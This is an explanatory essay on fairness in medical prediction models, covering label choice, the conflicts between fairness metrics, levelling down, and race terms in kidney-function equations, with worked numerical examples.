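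Even a perfect measure of illness might not pick the right people. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme, and this can be false. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of an emergency admission, which the programme would cut to 55%, and another has a 30% chance, which it would cut to 15%. A model that predicts admissions would rank the first patient higher, but the programme would reduce the second patient's risk by three times as much. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about software that flags people for outreach: a provider that chooses between models only by how accurately they predict will not, in general, get the most benefit from its programme.

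### Records of unequal care

Training a model to predict illness instead of cost fixes a label that measured the wrong kind of thing. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a problem that can remain even when the label measures the right kind of thing and every entry is correct. Doctors usually want to know how different patients would fare if they all received the same care, but records show how patients fared under the care they received, which depended on who they were. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias.

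Tal's main example dates from the mid-1990s, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building software to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. The team trained its models to predict whether a patient would die. Its neural network did well, rating a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

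The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death was true of the records. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The team decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler model. Years later, a newer kind of readable model showed the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease, which the rule-learning program had missed. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, suggests that the original network had probably learned these patterns too, without anyone knowing.

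A little algebra shows what went wrong. For any group of patients, let q be the share who get intensive care, d₁ the death rate with it and d₀ the death rate without it. If doctors chose at random whom to send to intensive care, the death rate in the records would be

r = q × d₁ + (1 − q) × d₀

Suppose 90% of asthmatics get intensive care, and their death rate is 5% with it and 20% without it. Their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%. Suppose only 10% of other patients get intensive care, and their death rate is 4% with it and 10% without it. Their recorded death rate is 9.4%. A model trained on these deaths will rate asthmatics as the safer group, even though they are twice as likely as other patients to die if they don't get intensive care. If the hospital then used the scores to decide who could go home, it would take away the treatment that had made the asthmatics' scores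 low.

Ten times as many records from the same hospital would only make the 6.5% figure more precise, because its doctors would still be treating asthmatics differently. Cleaning the data wouldn't help either, since nobody had miscounted the deaths. Looking only at the 10% of asthmatics who didn't get intensive care could give a misleadingly low death rate, because doctors don't choose patients at random and may have kept these ones out for being only mildly ill. An experiment could settle the matter, but as Tal notes, it would mean withholding special treatment from asthmatics.

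The developers therefore needed to know how the records came about. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) points out that many causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so developers also need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. In the pneumonia case, the computer scientists learned the likely explanation by talking to doctors.

Tal compares the problem to assessing the accuracy of atomic clocks. The second is defined using an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists estimate how far each clock departs from this ideal and include the uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way, against the outcomes patients would have if they all received equal care, and to include the uncertainty. By this standard, moving asthmatics up the queue makes the pneumonia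 model fairer and more accurate, although its predictions then match the recorded deaths less well.

This is a better idea of accuracy than matching the records, but the margin would be hard to calculate. Physicists can vary the density of the caesium atoms in a clock and work out what would happen at zero density, but a hospital can't vary the care of asthmatics in the same way. Tal accepts that methods for reporting this kind of information are still at an early stage in machine learning.

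Predicting risk under "equal care" also requires choosing which level of care to assume. In the example above, asthmatics have twice the death rate of other patients if nobody gets intensive care, but nearly the same death rate (5% against 4%) if everybody does. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs something closer to the first comparison, while a doctor deciding whom to move out of intensive care needs both. Tal says doctors may want several such predictions, and patients, managers and insurers may each define the target differently. He recommends consulting them about what the prediction is for.

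Unequal care affects diagnoses as well as deaths. Tal's example is skin cancer software trained on biopsy results. Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the records may contain too few of their early cancers, even if each biopsy is reliable. Some records have no label for many patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive care data in which a result exists only if a clinician ordered the test within a set time, such as 24 hours for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The researchers trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others. They could check their method against the truth only in simulations, because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been.

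*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) uses hypothetical cases and mathematics to argue that a model can correctly identify the most likely diagnosis and still lead a doctor or an insurer to underestimate the danger. Suppose that a patient with chest pain has an 80% chance of acid reflux and a 20% chance of a heart problem, and that the risk of dying within a month is 0.1% with reflux and 10% with the heart problem. The most likely diagnosis, reflux, suggests a risk of 0.1%, but the patient's overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times as high. By this argument, training a model on diagnoses is acceptable as long as the model reports more than the likeliest one.

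### Pain or visible damage

Doctors can agree that a patient has knee arthritis and still disagree about how severe it is. Radiologists usually judge severity from an X-ray using the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 that was developed decades ago in white British populations. Black Americans report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

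*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 *Nature Medicine* study in which Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported. Patients had answered questions about pain during everyday movements, such as straightening the knee, and their answers gave a score from 0 to 100. The team trained and tuned the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

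In the test group, the average pain scores of Black patients and other patients differed by 10.6 points. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%. Patients without a college degree also had more pain than those with one, and the prediction accounted for 30% of that gap, compared with 8% for the grade.

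This result depended on the racial makeup of the training set as well as on the label. The team also trained a network on reported pain after removing every Black patient from the training set. That network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, while networks trained on sets of the same size that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times as much.

The choice of measure could affect who gets an operation, because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe disease. When they defined severe disease by the network's score instead of the grade, keeping the total number of knees classed as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%.

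Grote and Keeling observe that the researchers treat reported pain as the truth when judging other measures. They also object that the researchers assume the causes lie inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. The results partly answer the second point. The network used only X-rays and predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race, so it wasn't simply identifying which patients were Black. But the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it used, and something visible on an X-ray can accompany pain without causing it. More than half of the racial gap in pain also remained unexplained.

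A more recent study of ordinary care shows that patients with less knee damage can have more pain. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, used a program to sort 20,030 patients at a large American health system into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had the worst damage but only moderate pain, about 4 out of 10, and 29% of its members were Black. Another had somewhat less damage but far more pain, about 8 out of 10, and 54% of its members were Black. In the first group, 85% of patients had a knee replacement at some point in the records, compared with 55% in the second. Among patients who had not yet had the operation, those in the high-pain group were also less likely to have one at any given time, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex,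 race, pain and X-ray grade.

The study doesn't establish that the patients in the high-pain group should have had more operations. Some may have declined surgery, and others may have had pain that a new knee wouldn't cure. But it does suggest that if a developer used past knee replacements as a label for needing one, the model would probably learn to put patients with visible damage ahead of patients with severe pain. It would then repeat the pattern in past decisions, much as the triage score did when its developers trained it on past admissions.

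### Mistakes and value judgements

One could argue that most of these cases are simply mistakes and have little to do with values. The makers of the care-management software wanted to find people with complex needs, and data on patients' health were enough to show, without any moral argument, that spending was a poor measure of need.

This reply is largely right about the cost label. The manufacturer checked the finding, confirmed it and worked on a replacement, rather than argue that expensive patients matter more. The reply is even stronger in the pneumonia case, since nobody on the team wanted to send asthmatics home just because doctors had been good at saving them.

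Correcting a mistake can still require a value judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the cost label a reasonable choice, since the programme was meant at least partly to save money. The algorithm's makers could have replaced total cost with avoidable cost or the number of chronic conditions, which in the experiment produced groups that were 21.0% and 26.7% Black. A count of conditions also treats a flare-up of high blood pressure as equal to one of heart failure. The two teams tried a label that combined health and cost, which required deciding how much weight to give each. Even if data can show that total spending is a bad measure of illness, they can't settle how much a health system should care about saving money.

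The reply fails for the knee because surgeons can agree on the evidence and still disagree about which case is more severe. Two surgeons might have one free place on their operating list and two patients, one with a badly worn joint and little pain, the other with mild wear and severe pain. They agree about both X-rays and believe both patients' accounts. One surgeon considers the first case more severe because the joint is failing and an operation can replace it. The other considers the second more severe because that patient is suffering more, and another X-ray would not show either surgeon to be wrong.

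Some of the surgeons' disagreement may be factual. A trial could show whether knee replacement relieves pain in people with mild wear, and if it doesn't, the second surgeon has a good reason to offer the place to the first patient. But if the trial showed that surgery would reduce the second patient's pain from 8 to 4 and let the first patient walk for an hour instead of ten minutes, the surgeons would still have to compare pain relief with the ability to walk. A developer who chooses any label for "benefit from surgery" makes that comparison for them.

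One way to tell the two kinds of case apart is to ask whether the people who chose a label would give it up after learning how it differed from what they wanted. The software's manufacturer was willing to give up its label. A surgeon who judges severity by damage may already know that damage is a poor guide to pain and still think it the right measure. Similarly, someone who wants to give scarce organs to the patients who will survive longest may already know that these are not always the sickest.

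## Can a model be fair to every group by every measure?

People who agree on what a model should predict can still disagree about whether its mistakes fall fairly on different groups. The best-known dispute about this began outside medicine in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. ProPublica's figures were correct, but so were those of Northpointe, the developer, which replied that a rating meant the same thing for both groups because the same share of people with that rating went on to reoffend.

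The problem is older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s found that several definitions of a fair school or employment test could not all hold at once.

### Four measures

Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose patients for a follow-up scan. Let Y be 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for those who don't, let S be the model's risk score, and let G be the patient's group. The model flags everyone whose score reaches a threshold. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four ways to compare how such a model treats different groups.

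Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. In its usual form, a share s of the patients with score s should have the disease, whichever group g they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

Equal positive predictive value (PPV) applies a similar idea to the flagged patients. The share of them who have the disease should be the same in every group:

PPV = P(Y = 1 | flagged, G = g)

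Equal error rates start from the patient's true condition instead. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill patients whom it misses. Both should be the same in every group:

FPR = P(flagged | Y = 0, G = g)

FNR = P(not flagged | Y = 1, G = g)

Equal selection rates require the model to flag the same share of each group, P(flagged | G = g), regardless of who is ill. This rarely makes sense for diagnosis. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have the disease, a model that flags 20% of each will miss at least a third of the ill patients in the first group and flag at least a ninth of the healthy patients in the second.

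The other measures all have an obvious appeal. A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the PPV. A patient who is ill wants to know how likely the model is to flag them, which depends on the false negative rate.

### Why the measures conflict

Let p be the prevalence, the share of a group who have the disease. In a group of N patients, Np are ill, and the model flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of healthy patients, N(1 − p), gives an identity that Chouldechova uses to explain the COMPAS dispute:

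FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates have to differ. (The exception is a model with no false positives, since its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in both groups.) The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 patients, each with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.2.

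| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy patients | 700 | 900 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 160 | about 53 |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 5.9% |

A healthy patient in the first group is nearly four times as likely to have an unnecessary scan. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded new offence within two years, so a rating with equal PPV was bound to have unequal error rates.

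Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give an example in the other direction. Their test has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups, but the disease has a prevalence of 20% in the first group and 30% in the second. A positive result therefore means a 50% chance of disease in the first group and a 63% chance in the second. Lowering the 63% to 50%, without changing how well the test tells patients apart, nearly doubles the second group's false positive rate to 39% and halves its false negative rate to 10%.

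Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They ask for three things: calibration within each group, the same average score for ill patients in every group, and the same average score for healthy patients in every group. Call these averages x for the ill and y for the healthy. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its prevalence, so

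p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

Since x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x is 1, which makes the division impossible. In that case y is 0, and the model gives every ill patient a score of 100% and every healthy patient a score of 0%. So a model can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal prevalence or its predictions are perfect.

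Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But coming close may be good enough. If the prevalences in the table were 11% and 10%, the false positive rates would be 6.6% and 5.9%, a difference few hospitals would worry about. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites work by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets, which found that trade-offs in practice are often smaller than the impossibility theorems suggest.

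Smola and Smola prove more broadly that, as long as two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every fairness test on a finite list and still fail another, even if prevalence is equal. Their definition of a test covers almost any comparison between the groups, so the failed test may be one that nobody has a reason to care about, such as whether the same share of each group is both flagged and left-handed.

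### Which mistakes matter

Holm, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in context*, argue that the right measure depends on what doctors will do with the result. They were commenting on a study that used AUC to judge bias in brain-scan software. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. They say that whether unequal AUC is wrong is an ethical question, so developers who want to equalise it should justify doing so. When a hospital screens people for cardiovascular disease, one could argue for equal false negative rates, because a missed case may lead to a preventable stroke. When doctors are deciding on an invasive follow-up procedure, false positives may matter too, and Holm and colleagues suggest that a measure such as AUC might then be more appropriate.

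The contrast between screening and follow-up is convincing, but AUC seems an odd choice for follow-up because it summarises performance across every possible threshold, while a hospital uses one. The false positive rate at that threshold would show more directly what share of healthy people in each group undergo the procedure unnecessarily.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compare uses of algorithms within a single hospital. For a sepsis alarm, they would compare how many cases it misses in each group at a fixed rate of alarms, and they cite evidence that each hour's delay in giving effective antibiotics lowers survival in septic shock by about 7.6%. A false alarm from a score that predicts death in hospital can waste staff time, and it may also lead doctors to discuss the goals of treatment with a family too early.

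Paulus and Kent draw a more general distinction. They call a prediction "polar" if everyone would prefer the same result. For example, patients who could benefit from a place in intensive care all want to rank high for it, and no parent wants a high score from a tool that screens for child abuse. But when a patient is deciding whether to take a statin, both patient and doctor simply want the score to be correct. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness between groups is a concern only for polar predictions, where people have competing claims, and that for other predictions it is enough that the model works properly for each group.

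In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, whose risk of heart disease is either 15% or 5%. Group A has 500 people at the higher risk, and group B has 100. The model gives everyone the correct score, and doctors offer a statin to anyone at 10% or above.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People offered a statin | 500 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 425/900, or 47% | 85/940, or 9% |
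| False negative rate | 25/100, or 25% | 45/60, or 75% |

The model's error rates make it look very unfair, but each person gets the advice that suits their own risk. To lower group A's false positive rate to 9%, doctors would have to refuse the drug to about 400 of the group's 500 higher-risk members, while still offering it to people in group B with the same risk.

But calibration can hide poor care. Suppose clinics rarely give people in group B the blood test that separates the two levels of risk. Without the test results, a model would score everyone in group B at 6%, the group's average risk. The scores would still be calibrated, but the 100 higher-risk people would not be offered a statin. So even for a non-polar decision, developers need to check how well the model distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk patients within each group.

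*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) points out that when care is scarce, the order of the patients matters more than their exact scores. If a programme has 50 places, it makes no difference whether the fiftieth patient's score is 30% or 40%. The case for equal false negative rates is also stronger here than with statins, because a patient who misses out loses the place to someone else. Equal rates would give people who need a place the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

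Some scores are used for both kinds of decision. Paulus and Kent give the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. Doctors use the formula to choose a safe dose of a drug and to help decide who has priority for a transplant. If a developer picks a single fairness measure for such a formula, it may be the wrong measure for one of the two uses.

### Equal but worse

A developer can make error rates equal by improving the model for the group it serves badly or by making it worse for the group it serves well. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another. If the developer degrades it until it misses 20% in both, 100 more people go undiagnosed for every 1,000 with cancer in the first group, and nobody in the second group is better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and questions whether anyone could justify it ethically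 or legally.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained models on two public collections of X-rays to recognise fractures, collapsed lungs and X-rays with nothing wrong. Some of their training methods penalised a model for treating groups differently. The researchers gradually increased this penalty until the gaps in error rates between groups closed, but no group gained. Wherever a model made fewer mistakes of one kind, it made more of the other. The models also became worse at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it, and their scores were less well calibrated.

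Making a model fairer does not always reduce its performance so much. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested corrections to software that reconstructs medical scans. One reduced the disparity between the sexes by a median of 16.5%, and the loss in diagnostic performance was mostly small.

Levelling down makes diagnosis worse for some people and better for nobody, so it is much harder to defend than a transfer, which makes one group worse off to benefit another. If a clinic has a fixed number of places, for example, raising the threshold for one group frees places for another. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, ask whether it is right to make a model worse for an advantaged group to improve outcomes for a disadvantaged one, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

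Designers can try to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst, instead of aiming for equality. *MEDFAIR* (2022), which compares fairness methods for medical images, argues that this may suit diagnosis better because it fits a doctor's duties to do good and avoid harm. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) adds that researchers should report a model's performance for each group as well as the gap between groups, since the gap can shrink because the model does better for one group or because it does worse for another.

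Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested a debiasing method on models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit, so that staff can look for beds sooner. The method aims to lower the highest false negative rate among groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together, while keeping overall accuracy high. The average false negative rate across these groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at one Boston hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at a children's hospital. Overall AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original. The groups' rates remained unequal, however. At the first hospital, the rate for American Indian or Alaska Native men was still about 21%, though this figure is very uncertain because they made up only 0.1% of the sample.

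Improving a model for the worst-off group can make it worse for others. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Models* describes a training method that concentrates on the group with the largest errors. The method cut a measure of calibration error for Black patients from 0.518 to 0.299, but calibration became slightly worse for white and Asian patients.

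That seems a good trade-off, but the principle also allows bad ones. Taken strictly, it would let a model's miss rate rise from 5% to 9% in a group of 100,000 people to lower it from 12% to 11% in a group of 500. A hospital could avoid this by setting a minimum standard instead, such as missing no more than 12% of cases in any group, but someone would then have to defend the choice of 12%.

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, used 366,825 American records of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. Their models overestimated how likely Black patients were to stop treatment early. The corrections the researchers tried narrowed some gaps, but often raised error rates for other groups or made the models less accurate overall.

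Even improving a single measure can have mixed results. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* reports that a standard recalibration made scores more accurate overall but widened the differences in calibration between groups, because it adjusted everyone's scores in the same way. Recalibrating each group separately does not always make error rates more equal. When Roy and colleagues did this with simulated patients, the gap in error rates shrank in only 19 of 48 runs, whereas giving each group its own threshold shrank it in all 48.

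### What the theorems leave open

Kleinberg and colleagues say they aren't recommending how to resolve conflicts between definitions of fairness. They also point out that their result applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. A hospital that gave up its model and went back to doctors' estimates of risk would face the same conflict, but would probably find it harder to measure.

The size of the conflict depends on how good the predictions are. In the earlier table, the false positive rates differed by 17 percentage points. If a better test raised the PPV to 0.9 and cut the false negative rate to 0.05 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 4.5% and 1.2%, a difference of about 3 points, and both groups would get better care. So a developer who finds unequal error rates should look for better data before attributing them to the mathematics.

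Every measure in this section except equal selection rates also treats the label as the truth. In the records Lett and colleagues used from the first hospital, 39% of visits by white patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by Black patients. The white patients may have been older or more seriously ill, or doctors may have been more willing to admit them. If doctors were turning away Black patients who needed a bed, the records would count those patients as correctly sent home, as in the triage example. Equalising the false negative rates wouldn't help these patients, because they wouldn't be counted as false negatives.

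Developers can at least choose a measure before they see the results. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a plan for a study in Oman, names false negatives as the most serious error, because they could deny support to a child who needs it. If the false negative rate differs by more than 10 percentage points between boys and girls, age groups or regions, the researchers will give the groups separate thresholds. The theorems don't determine whether 10 points is the right limit, but they suggest that if the share of children who need support differs between groups, thresholds that equalise false negative rates may well leave the groups with different PPVs. The researchers plan to report both false negative rates and PPVs.

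## Who decides what counts as a normal kidney or lung?

Comparing a model's errors between groups requires a record of who is ill. For many conditions, that record comes from checking a measurement against what is normal, so someone has to decide whose bodies set the norm.

In spirometry, a patient takes a full breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a tube. One result is FEV1, the volume of air that comes out in the first second. A reading of 3.5 litres means little on its own, because tall people breathe out more than short people and young adults more than old ones. Software therefore compares the reading with the one a reference equation predicts for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. Researchers derive the equation from a sample of people they consider healthy, called the reference population.

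Doctors express the result as a percentage of the predicted value or as a z-score, which in its simplest form is

z = (measured value − predicted value) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how much healthy people of that kind vary. Doctors usually call a reading abnormal if z is below −1.645, which puts it in the bottom 5% of the reference population.

Suppose a patient can blow out 3.5 litres of air in one second, a measure called FEV1. Healthy people of the same age, sex and height average 4.0 litres in one city and 4.6 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The patient's reading is 88% of the predicted value by the first city's average, with a z-score of −1.0, which is normal, but 76% by the second city's, with a z-score of −2.2, which counts as impaired. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gives a 10% disability rating for an FEV1 of 71% to 80%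 of the predicted value, so a veteran with this reading might get compensation under the second norm but not the first.

Both averages could be accurate, and more measurements wouldn't settle which city's average doctors should compare the patient with. That choice is normative when jobs, transplants or compensation depend on it. For decades, American doctors based it partly on race.

### The race term in kidney estimates

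Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it directly, they infuse a chemical into the blood and track how quickly it leaves in the urine. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

A 1999 equation for estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of kidney function, raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients. Its developers had found that Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than white patients with the same measured GFR. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that only 187 of the 1,628 patients whose data were used to develop the equation were Black, and that study staff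 assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

In 2009, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) produced a successor from ten studies with 8,254 participants, 31.5% of them Black. It raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the formula is

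GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 has an estimated GFR of 21.4 if the laboratory records him as Black and 18.5 if it doesn't. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20, so the man recorded as Black would have to wait until his kidneys got worse.

Kidney specialists disagreed about whether to keep the race term. MDedge quotes one, Nwamaka Eneanya, as saying that nobody had thought about the repercussions of using race. Levey, the first author of the 1999 equation, and colleagues proposed a more cautious approach that would keep the estimates accurate without disadvantaging any racial group. They wanted doctors to tell patients that the equation used race, accommodate those who declined to identify themselves by race, and make more use of cystatin C,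 another substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys filter.

### The kidney task force

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) announced a joint task force to reassess the race term. Its 2021 interim report, *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, by Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, describes how the task force worked.

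The leaders of the two organisations chose the co-chairs and the initial members. The co-chairs then asked the leaders to appoint patients, an expert on drug dosing and an expert on public health surveillance. Of the 14 people who signed the interim report, eight worked in kidney departments, including Eneanya. All 14 worked for American institutions. Laboratories in other countries also used the American equations, but no doctors or patients from those countries were on the panel.

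At the first meeting, members disclosed their biases and earlier involvement in the issue to one another. They met weekly, heard experts in private and agreed to keep their deliberations confidential so that people would speak frankly. In January 2021, they invited opinions at three public forums, one for students and trainees, one for health professionals and scientists, and one for patients, families and the wider public. Because the deliberations were confidential, outsiders couldn't see how the members weighed those opinions.

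The task force identified 26 approaches, ranging from the race-based equations then in use to methods still under development, and ASN (2021) reports that it narrowed these to five by consensus. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six criteria it applied:

- whether laboratories could get a standardised test
- how easily they could adopt the approach
- how diverse the population behind the equation was
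- how well the estimates matched measured GFR
- what the change would do to care, research and the tracking of disease
- how well the approach served patients

Only the fourth is purely a matter of accuracy, and the list gives no weights for trading one criterion against another.

The two organisations had partly settled the question before the task force finished. The National Kidney Foundation's *Reassessing Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* lists the objectives they announced with the interim report: equations should not include race, and any replacement should be accurate and should not introduce bias or inaccuracy for some groups more than others. The task force could still choose among race-free methods, but after that announcement it could hardly have recommended keeping the race term.

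In September 2021, the task force recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation, which the developers had refitted to the old data without race. Lesley Inker, who led the study behind the equation, sat on the task force. Her expertise was useful, but the task force was judging a member's own work. Cynthia Delgado, one of the co-chairs, said the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor".

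### Where the errors went

The developers compared the 2021 equation with the old one in 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black, whose GFR had been measured directly. They also tested the old equation without its race term, a version some hospitals had already adopted. The table gives the median error for each group.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
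| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, race term left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The 2021 equation's typical error for Black patients is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and its estimates for everyone else are less accurate. The gap between the groups more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the objective of not introducing bias for some groups more than others. Still, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of measured GFR with all three equations.

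Whether this was an improvement depends on which mistakes are worse, as with any threshold for treatment. Overestimating kidney function can delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list. Underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis, too small a dose of a drug or the rejection of a healthy kidney donor. Black Americans develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of white Americans and are less likely to get a transplant, which is a good reason to worry more about overestimating their kidney function.

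The reference population also affected the result. When the developers varied the weight of Black participants in the data from 0% to 100%, errors shifted from one group to the other but the gap stayed the same. The actual share of 31.5% depended on which ten studies they had pooled and was well above the Black share of the US population. Even a sample that matched the population would have favoured one group's accuracy over another's, as did the device that applied a single correction to every skin tone. The estimates would have been less accurate for Black patients and more accurate for everyone else.

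In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that the old equations gave Black and non-Black patients the same recommendations at the same measured GFR. He says removing race will take a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease away from a projected 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults and move others to a less severe stage. The table supports part of this argument, since the old equation treated the groups more alike, though not exactly alike. Many of the 5.51 million probably have a GFR close to the threshold for diagnosis, because the new equation changes most estimates by only a few points. But some of them will have kidney disease that their doctors miss under the new equation.

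Delanaye (2024) objects that the 2021 equation does not let patients have their race used for a more accurate estimate, and proposes giving them the choice. This respects patients who want the best estimate for their own treatment. It works less well for transplants, where patients compete for organs, because a Black patient could gain waiting time by leaving out their race.

A better test would reduce the need to choose. An equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, was more accurate than the 2021 equation based on creatinine alone and had smaller differences between groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes work by Hsu and colleagues, who found that dropping race made creatinine equations less accurate, even after allowing for other influences on creatinine, but that race made no difference to accuracy with cystatin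 C. This suggests that the race term made up for a weakness in the creatinine test, although nobody has fully explained what it was a proxy for.

### Giving back waiting time

In June 2022, the network that runs organ transplantation in the United States required hospitals to use race-free estimates of kidney function for everyone joining the kidney waiting list. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did not help Black patients already on the list, who might have joined it later than they should have. The network also made hospitals correct these patients' waiting times.

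*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that by April 2024, 109 of the 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre had received credit for extra waiting time. They gained an average of 2.7 years, with a median of 1.7 years and a range from one month to 21 years. Another 26 already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list, and nine had died. The remaining 104 received no credit because the centre lacked the laboratory results showing when they should have qualified.

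Only about half of the patients still waiting received a correction. Those with gaps in their records may well have had less regular care. If so, the correction missed some of the people who needed it most. The figures don't measure how much of the racial gap in transplants came from the equation. Delgado and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had conclusively attributed disparities in kidney care to the race term, and that Black patients were already less likely to get a transplant in the 1980s and 1990s, before hospitals used these equations.

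### Whose lungs are healthy?

A kidney equation estimates something that doctors could measure directly, so researchers can check the estimate against that measurement. With lungs, a spirometer already measures how much air a patient breathes out, and the equation supplies only the norm for comparison. If two lung equations give different values for a healthy person's reading, researchers could not resolve the difference with a better spirometer.

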